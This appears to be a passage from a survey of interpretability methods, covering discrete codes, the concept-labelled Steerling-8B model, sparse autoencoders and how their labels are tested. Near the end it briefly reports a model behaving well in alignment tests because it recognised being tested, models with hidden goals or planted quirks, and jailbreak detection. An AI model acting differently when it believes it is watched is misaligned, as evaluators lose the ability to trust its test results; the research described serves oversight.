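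A codebook always produces separate codes, even if the hidden states vary smoothly. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, fitted eight codes to a frozen video model and compared how often each code occurred in clips of different actions. The frequencies differed by more than chance would explain, but knowing a code gave at most 0.117 bits of information about the kind of action. Telling two equally common kinds apart takes one bit. Different actions mostly shared the same codes in different proportions. Liu did not name the codes and concluded that the model represents these actions as matters of degree.

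### Codes as steps in reasoning

Language models often solve problems by writing out their reasoning before the answer, which takes time. Some newer models reason in continuous vectors instead of words, but those vectors are hard to train and interpret. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the written steps with codes. They turned about a million written solutions into images, used a text-recognition model to compress each image into a short series of vectors, and learned a codebook of 10,000 codes for those vectors. They then added the codes to a language model's vocabulary, so the model could produce a code as it would a word.

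The model first learned from examples that contained a problem, a series of codes and an answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, then improved its choice of codes. The table compares this method with writing out the reasoning and with answering immediately. A model with 4 billion parameters attempted the GSM8K problems, which are grade-school mathematics, and a model with 8 billion attempted the MATH-500 problems, which are competition mathematics. Length is the average number of codes or tokens before the answer.

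| Reasoning before the answer | GSM8K, % correct | Length | MATH-500, % correct | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 0 | 33.5 | 0 |
| Codes, learned from examples | 47.4 | 6.4 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Codes, with reinforcement learning | 62.2 | 6.5 | 54.0 | 29.5 |
| Written out, learned from examples | 83.1 | 119.8 | 69.4 | 310.6 |

Codes make the reasoning much shorter but also much less accurate. The loss of accuracy might be larger in a fully equal comparison, because the models that wrote out their reasoning were not trained with reinforcement learning. Enlarging the codebook from 2,500 to 10,000 codes improved the results, but going up to 40,000 did not.

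The model produces each of these codes and uses it in later steps, so they are part of the computation, unlike codes fitted to a frozen model. The model does better with them than when it answers immediately, which suggests that they help. But its hidden states remain continuous, and a single code may stand for a calculation that happens in those states. Short sequences can also carry a lot of information, since six codes from a list of 10,000 allow 10²⁴ different sequences.

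A separate decoder translates the whole series of codes into text. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his total weekly distance. The decoder's text had the correct arithmetic (3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540) but gave the distances in miles. In another problem, the decoder replaced "Eliza" with "Ethan". Chang and colleagues consider such errors trivial because the arithmetic and the answers were right.

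The correct numbers are encouraging because the decoder receives only the codes and cannot copy from the question. But the decoder learned to produce text that resembles written solutions, so it might fill a gap with a likely step, just as it filled in a likely name. A reader can catch a wrong name by looking at the question, but can't check in the same way whether the model took a particular step. Reinforcement learning doesn't settle this either, because it rewards codes whose translation leads a second model to the right answer, and a translation can do that without accurately describing the first model's reasoning. A better test would be to replace one code and see whether the translated step and the model's answer change in the same way.

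*Thinking Without Words* (2026) adds new tokens that have no meaning at first, and trains a model to write a short series of them before its answer. Written reasoning guides the choice of tokens early in training, and the model then learns to produce them from the problem alone. The model can come to rely on these tokens even though the training doesn't require any single token to stand for something a person could name.

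## Steerling-8B: a language model trained with labelled concepts

Koh and colleagues' bird model had 112 named concepts, labelled by people. Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, extends the same design to more than 33,000 concepts, and other models chose and labelled nearly all of them. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Nearly all measurements of it come from its developer, Guide Labs, mainly in the technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

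Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B instead uses a method called diffusion. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, before moving on to the next block. It learned to do this by predicting tokens that were blanked out at random during training.

### Where the names come from

To train named concepts into a language model, designers need to know which concepts occur in each piece of training text. Guide Labs built an automated pipeline, Atlas, to label text with its concepts. Atlas split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each passage 10 to 15 tags, such as "video games" or "fishing techniques". This produced 14 million different tags.

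Atlas turned each tag into a vector and grouped nearby vectors into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Atlas discarded about 17,000 with low scores. Mistral then named and described the rest, and the pipeline merged near-duplicates. Including roughly 126 extra labels for tone, references to demographic groups and safety-related subjects, the library has 33,732 entries, of which about 38 per cent are scientific and 8 per cent medical.

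A smaller network learned to assign these labels from 2.3 million passages, then labelled about 11 billion passages containing more than a trillion tokens. Mistral rated the network's labels on new passages on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present, and the average was 2.94. Guide Labs counts a 2 as a success, but the rating instructions define a 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention, so many of the labels Steerling-8B learned from are loose. Mistral also wrote the tags and names it later checked, though people who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral did.

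A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also tested the names on people. In the first stage, nine people assessed 100 concepts. For each concept, typically three of them saw a list of words unusually common in passages with that label, suggested names and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and an incoherent or noisy list in 17 per cent.

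Eight people then rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who had written each name. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other people had written averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. This is good evidence that Atlas's names usually fit the words, although Mistral had an advantage over the human namers because it had seen the tags and they had not. But the study covered only about one concept in a thousand, and it didn't test whether Steerling-8B's own units match the names.

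### Splitting a word's score

In an ordinary language model, the last hidden state goes straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two. From the hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, one small network computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each named concept. Another does the same for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which have no names during training. Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each concept's vector by its activation and adds up the results, so that

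h = k̂ + û + ε,

where h is the hidden state, k̂ is the total for the named concepts, û is the total for the discovered ones, and the residual ε is whatever is left of the hidden state. In the finished model, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones contribute. The module therefore selects concepts from a finite list, as a codebook does, but their strengths remain graded.

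Because the output layer is linear, each token's score splits in the same way. Suppose the word "stocks" has a score of 2.4, made up of 1.6 from a named concept for investing, 0.5 from a discovered concept and 0.3 from the residual. Removing the named concept leaves exactly 0.8. The effect on what the model writes also depends on the scores of other words. If "bonds" has a score of 1.5, including 1.0 from the same concept, the removal leaves it with 0.5. If these were the only two words, the probability of "stocks" would fall from 71 to 57 per cent.

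The contributions add up to the score even if the concepts are bad, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If the vector for investing were meaningless and contributed 5.0 to "stocks", the residual would contribute −3.1 and the total would still be 2.4. With the residual included, the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would without the module. Removing a concept changes the score only because the residual keeps its old value. An exact decomposition is therefore informative only if the residual is small and training has given the concepts the right meanings.

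A design without a residual would avoid this problem. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described one for Guide Labs and reported that it performed almost as well as ordinary models. But when the company later compared small models with and without a residual, those without it were much less capable. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing gives 25 per cent, accuracy was around 31 per cent without the residual and 36 per cent with it. These findings are hard to reconcile, but one possible explanation is that the later design compresses the discovered concepts' vectors to save memory, which leaves more for the residual to carry.

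### Training the concepts to match their names

Steerling-8B's training minimises the sum of four losses:

language loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss.

The language loss measures how well the model predicts the missing tokens. The concept loss compares its named concepts with Atlas's labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage, the model first has to estimate the probability that the concept appears at least once:

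1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at each token. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. If Atlas assigned the label, the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45, and if it did not, the loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. The formula treats every unassigned label as absent, so it also penalises the model for noticing a concept that Atlas missed.

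The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply the part of the hidden state that remains after subtracting the vectors of the concepts that Atlas labelled. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered totals, to discourage the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones. Training also removes some of the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it.

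As a further precaution against leakage, Guide Labs has the module use Atlas's labels in place of the model's own activations for the named concepts early in training. The module gradually switches to the model's activations and uses only those by the end of training. In a test on smaller models, switching completely during the main stage of training didn't affect how well they predicted text. But the match between the concepts' names and the words they promoted was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 for models that kept using the labels half the time. So a model can predict text equally well with worse-grounded concepts, much as a neuro-symbolic predictor can answer correctly through a reasoning shortcut.

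### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how an intervention will change the output's score. |
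| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately says what its variable encodes. |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest. |

Two of the definition's properties, nativeness and agreement, are guaranteed by the design as long as the intervention changes a concept inside the module and leaves the residual alone. Both follow from the sum. Validity, interpretation and coverage depend on how training went, so they need experimental evidence.

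The conditions for a causal explanation also don't guarantee that a concept's name fully describes what it encodes. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation using this concept can satisfy nativeness, agreement and validity, because it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the number. It fails interpretation because the name leaves out the gender information. Guide Labs also says that the definition covers only particular kinds of explanation, and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

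### The cost of built-in labels

To measure the concept module's effect on the loss, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models. Two generated text from left to right and two used diffusion, and one family of each type had the module. The company concludes that the module adds a small, fixed amount to the loss across three orders of magnitude of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training).

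The models that Guide Labs trained both with and without the module used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of about 50-fold. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no matching model without the module. The offset also changed with compute. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much compute reduced the loss of the diffusion models by about 11 per cent without the module and 15 per cent with it. For the left-to-right models, the reductions were about 13 per cent without it and 15 per cent with it. For both types of model, the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap.

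The gap therefore narrowed as the models grew. Guide Labs attributes this to the size of the concept library, which makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't show how large the gap is at 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Developers can therefore forecast roughly how well such a model will do, but they can't tell from that forecast how well it would have done without the module.

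Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, the test of grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Training compute | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
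| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of these models on average. This is roughly right, since its score is 11 per cent below their mean of 57.8, but OLMo 2 7B is 15.7 points ahead. The claim that Steerling-8B beats models with comparable budgets holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not for LLaDA, which also used about twice the compute and is 10.2 points ahead. LLaDA is the closest match in design, because both are diffusion models.

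Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek because of GSM8K, and without that test it trails both. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during a final stage of training on 150 billion tokens, which included much more mathematics, so the lead probably comes more from the choice of data than from the architecture. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses may also be unrelated to its concepts. Guide Labs traced a decline on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to a schedule that blanked out too many tokens late in the main stage of training. The benchmarks show that a model with built-in labels can be reasonably capable, but they can't isolate the labels' effect on performance.

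### Four measures of interpretability

Guide Labs tracked four measures as its models grew, and all four improved with compute.

| Measure | What it tests | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the named concepts match Atlas's labels | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | Whether the named and discovered totals are uncorrelated | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (from 0 to 1) | How much of a token's score comes from named and discovered concepts | 0.876 |
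| Known concept alignment (from 1 to 5) | Whether the words that a concept promotes match its name | 3.77 |

Some improvement was to be expected, because training directly reduces the concept and independence losses and raises concept contribution by shrinking the residual. The trend was also less smooth within Steerling-8B's own training. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main stage, and Guide Labs changed the training method to bring it down.

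The concept loss is hard to interpret because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. Atlas assigned about eight labels to each passage when Guide Labs tested it. If the reported loss is an average over concepts, as its size suggests, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. Steerling-8B's 0.002 is hardly better. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting named concepts. This means that when a case where the label applies is compared with one where it doesn't, the first has the higher activation 96.2 per cent of the time. The test shows that the concepts track Atlas's labels well, but it can't reveal mistakes in those labels.

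Concept contribution doesn't measure how much the *named* concepts contribute on their own, because it counts them together with the discovered ones. In the "stocks" example, the two kinds supplied 2.1 of 2.4 points, or 0.875, which is almost exactly Steerling-8B's average. The figure would be the same if the named concept had supplied 0.1 and the discovered one 2.0. The release announcement also reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but that test kept the discovered concepts too.

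Three-quarters of the model's concepts are discovered ones, so people must work out what they mean after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labels them by looking at the tokens that each one promotes most. Some promote British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, or broken characters. On a combined measure of coherence, the discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and those that had labels during training mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp.

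Known concept alignment is the most convincing of the four measures because it had already reached 3.73 by the end of the main stage of training, which didn't optimise it directly. A score of 4 means that most of the words a concept makes likelier fit its name, with some noise. The score depends only on those words, not on whether the concept becomes active at the right times. Mistral, which had named most of the concepts, was again the judge. None of the four measures tests directly for leakage.

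### Steering with named concepts

If the concepts are named correctly, strengthening one should change the text in the way its name suggests. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, gives the example of a prompt that begins a list of things to know before starting. Without steering, the model continued it with instructions for installing computer games, but strengthening a concept for tenancy law can steer the continuation of such a prompt towards tenancy law. In tests of 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, steering made the target concepts much more evident, and the text kept 84 per cent of its original quality score.

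The technical report compares steering with describing the concept in the prompt, on 72 random concepts. Mistral scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before the final stage | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
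| Description in the prompt, before the final stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the final stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, finished model | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than a prompt does but reduces quality more, and the finished model's combined score only about equals what prompting had achieved earlier. Before the final stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Guide Labs explains that training had never included such an intervention, so the validity condition had failed. In the final stage, Guide Labs trained the model to activate the injected concept and to favour words associated with it. This improved steering, but the results now partly measure how well the model learned to respond to steering.

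Steering also differs from the exact edit described earlier. It adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in layers before the concept module, and those layers can transform it in ways that the decomposition doesn't describe. Removing a concept can also have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing from the tokens' scores, "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, as intended, but unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The concept had been lowering their scores, which is not obvious from its name. The company's solution is to remove only the positive contributions.

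Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that changing concepts in Steerling-8B reduced harmful answers from 80 to 29 per cent on a set of dangerous prompts. The paper says this is better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA. The method suppressed some concepts and also copied in the whole pattern of activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that". Copying in a refusal could make the model refuse harmless requests too, and the result gives little evidence about whether any one concept has the right name.

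### The computation before the concepts

In *simulus shortform* on LessWrong, simulus objected that Steerling-8B seems to be an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Rewarding activations for matching labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

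The exact decomposition answers part of this objection, because it shows that a named concept affects the final score and lets anyone calculate by how much. But it doesn't show that the concept has the right name, or that it played any part in the earlier computation that led to the score. The module comes after all 32 layers and calculates the concepts from the finished hidden state. By then, the layers may already have determined the output using features that aren't in Atlas's library.

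Guide Labs' own example shows how much this leaves unexplained. A version of the model trained to answer questions recommends diversifying when asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock. For one passage of the answer, the concepts that contributed most were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These describe what the passage is about and how it is written. An answer that recommended buying the single stock could easily have a similar list, so the list doesn't explain why the model recommended diversifying. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to sets of features also applies, since the list doesn't record how the concepts are related.

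The system retrieves training passages that resemble the model's output. Guide Labs says in the technical report that this doesn't show which passages caused the output, so the claim that the model can trace its output to its training data also needs qualifying.

Outside tests are scarce, although the company has released the base model's weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* redraws the architecture as a diagram to help others reproduce it, but doesn't test whether the concepts match their names. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports experiments that replace Steerling-8B's predicted activations with chosen values. It also examines Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. It concludes that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors, even when the models' internal representations are nearly perfect, so a readable concept may not be useful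 for controlling a model. But the paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, when only about 8 per cent are, so the concept library may cover medicine in less detail than the researchers assumed.

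## Labels attached after training

Most of Steerling-8B's concepts had no names until its training was over. Ordinary language models don't have a list of concepts to name, and most of their individual units are polysemantic. Researchers therefore have to divide such a model's hidden states into parts before they can label them.

### Rewriting a hidden state

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a finished model's hidden states through a layer where only a few units are active at a time. Each unit in this layer corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space, and together the directions form a dictionary, usually with many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. If the model stores its features in superposition, a good dictionary should have a separate entry for each one.

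An encoder calculates how active each entry is. Suppose the hidden state is (1.2, 1.6), and one entry has encoder weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a bias, or fixed offset, of −0.2. Its activation is 0.72 + 1.28 − 0.2 = 1.8. The encoder would set a negative result to zero. A decoder then multiplies each active entry's direction by its activation and adds the results. If this entry's direction is also (0.6, 0.8) and no other entry is active, the reconstruction is (1.08, 1.44).

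When every direction has length 1, training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the activations,

where λ sets how heavily activity counts. With λ at 0.4, the example costs 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Two other entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), could copy the state exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, but they would cost 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12. The penalty therefore favours the single entry. It also discourages perfect copies, because raising that entry's activation to 2 would remove the error but cost 0.80.

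The language model stays unchanged, as it does with a codebook fitted to a frozen model, but the entries keep graded strengths. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had first tried to build models whose units could be understood without such a translation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that even models with only one active unit at a time had polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

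They explain this with a single on-off unit in a model that encounters four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the unit responds only to the first situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it pushes the unit toward having two meanings. Gao and colleagues later had more success by making a model's weights sparse instead of its activations.

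### From 4,096 entries to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model whose feedforward block had 512 units. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of the block's activation vectors, and mainly studied the one with 4,096. That dictionary had separate entries for Arabic script, Hebrew and base64, a code for writing computer data as letters and digits.

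One of the researchers rated how interpretable 162 entries and units were without knowing which were which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The researcher considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the entries and 0 for the units. A score of 0 meant the researcher couldn't guess what the unit represented.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active at each token. An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge was active for descriptions of it in several languages and for pictures of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. But 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's entries were dead, meaning that they were never active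 in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read enough passages to name millions of entries by hand. A few months before the first of these dictionaries, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automatic method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages with a unit's activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the unit. GPT-4 then predicted the unit's activations from the description alone, and the description's score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

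Bricken and colleagues gave the same job to Claude, which made 540 predictions for each entry or unit. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rank the tokens correctly by activation and about 0 if the order is random. Dictionary entries scored significantly better than the original units. In a second test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which words an entry or unit makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for entries and 58 per cent for units, against 50 per cent for guessing.

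A label can score well and still be much too broad. Suppose an entry responds only to English football clubs, but its label is "sport". If the test mixes the passages that activate the entry most strongly with random text, "sport" predicts almost as well as the right label, because little of the random text is about sport. Bricken and colleagues made a similar criticism of the original method, that for rarely active entries it mostly tests whether a description can tell strong activations from zero, and they sampled weaker activations too. A stricter test would add passages about tennis and French football, which fit the label but don't activate the entry.

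An average score can also hide bad entries. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine a dictionary in which many entries each respond to one pair of words, but the only useful entries are a few unintelligible ones. The dictionary's average score would still be excellent. They recommend weighting each entry's score by how often it is active.

### Labels found by logical search

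Using one language model to explain another leaves people with a second network they don't understand. Concept induction replaces the explaining model with logical reasoning. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) used it to try to name each of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of an image network. The network sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, with about 86 per cent accuracy.

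For each neuron, the researchers collected the photographs that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20 per cent. People had already listed the objects in these photographs. The researchers matched the objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, and a reasoner searched for an expression that was true of the first group and false of the second. The expression could be a single class, such as "cross_walk", or a combination, such as "footboard and chain". The network never received the object lists or the hierarchy.

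The search scores an expression by its coverage, the share of all the photographs that it sorts correctly. All 50 neurons that were ever active got a label with a coverage of at least 0.96. Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and accepted it if at least 80 per cent of the new pictures activated the neuron at all. The table shows five of the results.

| Label | Coverage | New pictures of the label that activated the neuron (%) | Other pictures that did (%) |
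|---|---|---|---|
| Cross_walk | 0.994 | 88.7 | 28.9 |
| Skyscraper | 0.992 | 99.4 | 54.9 |
| Building | 0.997 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| Fire_hydrant | 0.990 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Paper_towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Only 20 of the 50 labels passed. In a statistical test on further held-out pictures, 19 of the 20 neurons with these labels, all except the one labelled "building", responded significantly more strongly to what their label named than to other things.

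Coverage was a poor guide because it counts both groups of photographs together. If 10 photographs activate a neuron and 990 don't, an expression that fits none of the 1,000 has a coverage of 0.99, because it correctly excludes the 990. A search through 2 million classes will also find some expressions that fit by chance. It was therefore essential to test the labels on new pictures. A label that has only been fitted to known examples deserves little trust, whether a person, a language model or a reasoner proposed it.

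GPT-4 was given the object lists for the same photographs, and its labels for 27 neurons passed testing. Many of these labels named whole scenes, such as "Living Room" or "Street Scene", which are close to the categories the network was trained to output. Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because its accepted labels were more varied (19 different labels to GPT-4's 14) and people can inspect each step of the search. But people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand, and labels written by other people were better still.

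Most of the accepted neurons also responded to many other things. To tell users how far to trust a label, Dalal and colleagues measured how often unrelated pictures activate its neuron at different strengths. About 12 per cent of pictures without a buffet activated the "buffet" neuron to more than 20 per cent of its maximum. They conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12 per cent of cases, but this doesn't follow. If one picture in 100 shows a buffet, even a neuron that detects every buffet will also respond to about 12 of the other 99 pictures, so more than 90 per cent of its detections will be wrong.

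Combinations of neurons were more selective than single neurons. Four neurons responded to skyscrapers, and all four were active for 81 per cent of skyscraper pictures but only 13 per cent of other pictures. We would expect this from a distributed representation, and it suggests that single neurons were the wrong thing to label.

### What a reconstruction loses

A dictionary can explain only the part of a hidden state that it reproduces. Bricken and colleagues measured how much their dictionaries preserved by replacing the feedforward block's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions while the model predicted text. The dictionary with 4,096 entries preserved 79 per cent of the block's contribution to the predictions, and the one with 131,072 preserved 94.5 per cent. They warn against reading these percentages as the share of the block that people now understand, because each further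 gain may need many more entries and not every entry is clearly interpretable. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's hidden states.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the entries are the right ones either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation.

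### Dictionaries that change with size and training

The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had one entry for base64. The one with 4,096 entries had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. These distinctions were real ones for the model, which reads text in chunks. Two neighbouring digits would have been merged into one chunk, so a digit on its own means that the next character isn't a digit. Few people would have listed "base64 that encodes ordinary text" as a concept in advance, and finding such concepts is an advantage over built-in labels.

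Splitting can also go wrong because of the sparsity penalty, as *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes. Suppose the hidden state for "horse" is (1, 1), where the first number means "animal" and the second distinguishes horses from other animals. With a separate entry for each, the activations add up to 2. A single entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41, so training favours it, and the "animal" entry stays inactive whenever a horse appears. The "animal" entry still activates only for animals, so a person or language model that reads only the passages that activate it will label it "animals" without detecting that it excludes horses.

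Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found that some of the extra entries in a larger sparse autoencoder dictionary contain new information, while others divide up information that a smaller dictionary already held. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, conclude that there is no single correct dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared dictionary entries for image models with concepts that people had marked, and found that moderately sized dictionaries matched best.

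Retraining changes the entries too. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models from different random starts and fitted a dictionary to each. The median entry had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for the models' own units, but many entries still had no close counterpart. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize consistency between training runs.

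Standard benchmarks don't reveal this problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.797 on a test of how well single entries detect concepts, compared with 0.805 for one trained on all of it. But according to the paper, dictionaries that behave alike need not contain the same features.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

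By 2025, Smith and colleagues had spent much of their time on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the tool was useful outside interpretability. They tested it on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The detectors were trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. The researchers expected detectors built from dictionary entries to do well, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to depend on coincidences in the training data.

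The competing method, a linear probe, learns a single direction in the hidden state from labelled examples. It had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. Combining about 20 entries worked on familiar kinds of prompt but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

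The reconstruction lost some of the information. When the researchers trained probes on reconstructed hidden states, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. No entry in the dictionary could fairly be labelled "harmful intent", although training on labelled examples quickly produced a direction that worked. Smith and colleagues don't know whether the concept was missing from the dictionary or whether the model has no such simple concept.

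In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found no way of adding dictionary entries to ordinary probes that consistently improved them. They wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

Google DeepMind's team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's broader move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems with whatever method works. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had defended reverse engineering against Krueger in 2022, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now thinks it spent too long improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing what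 a better score would make possible.

One of its examples is an audit of Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in alignment tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's hidden states, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. Directions taken from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler direction.

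### What the dictionaries are still good for

The same team still recommends sparse autoencoders when nobody knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits them with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model and with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. In a smaller success, Smith and colleagues found that an entry for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such faults too.

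A label used for discovery can be wrong fairly often, because it only has to point a researcher towards something worth checking, but labels can be too unreliable even for that. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes tests on models with deliberately planted quirks, such as one about Italian food. The researchers left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because the labels of the active entries were too noisy on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

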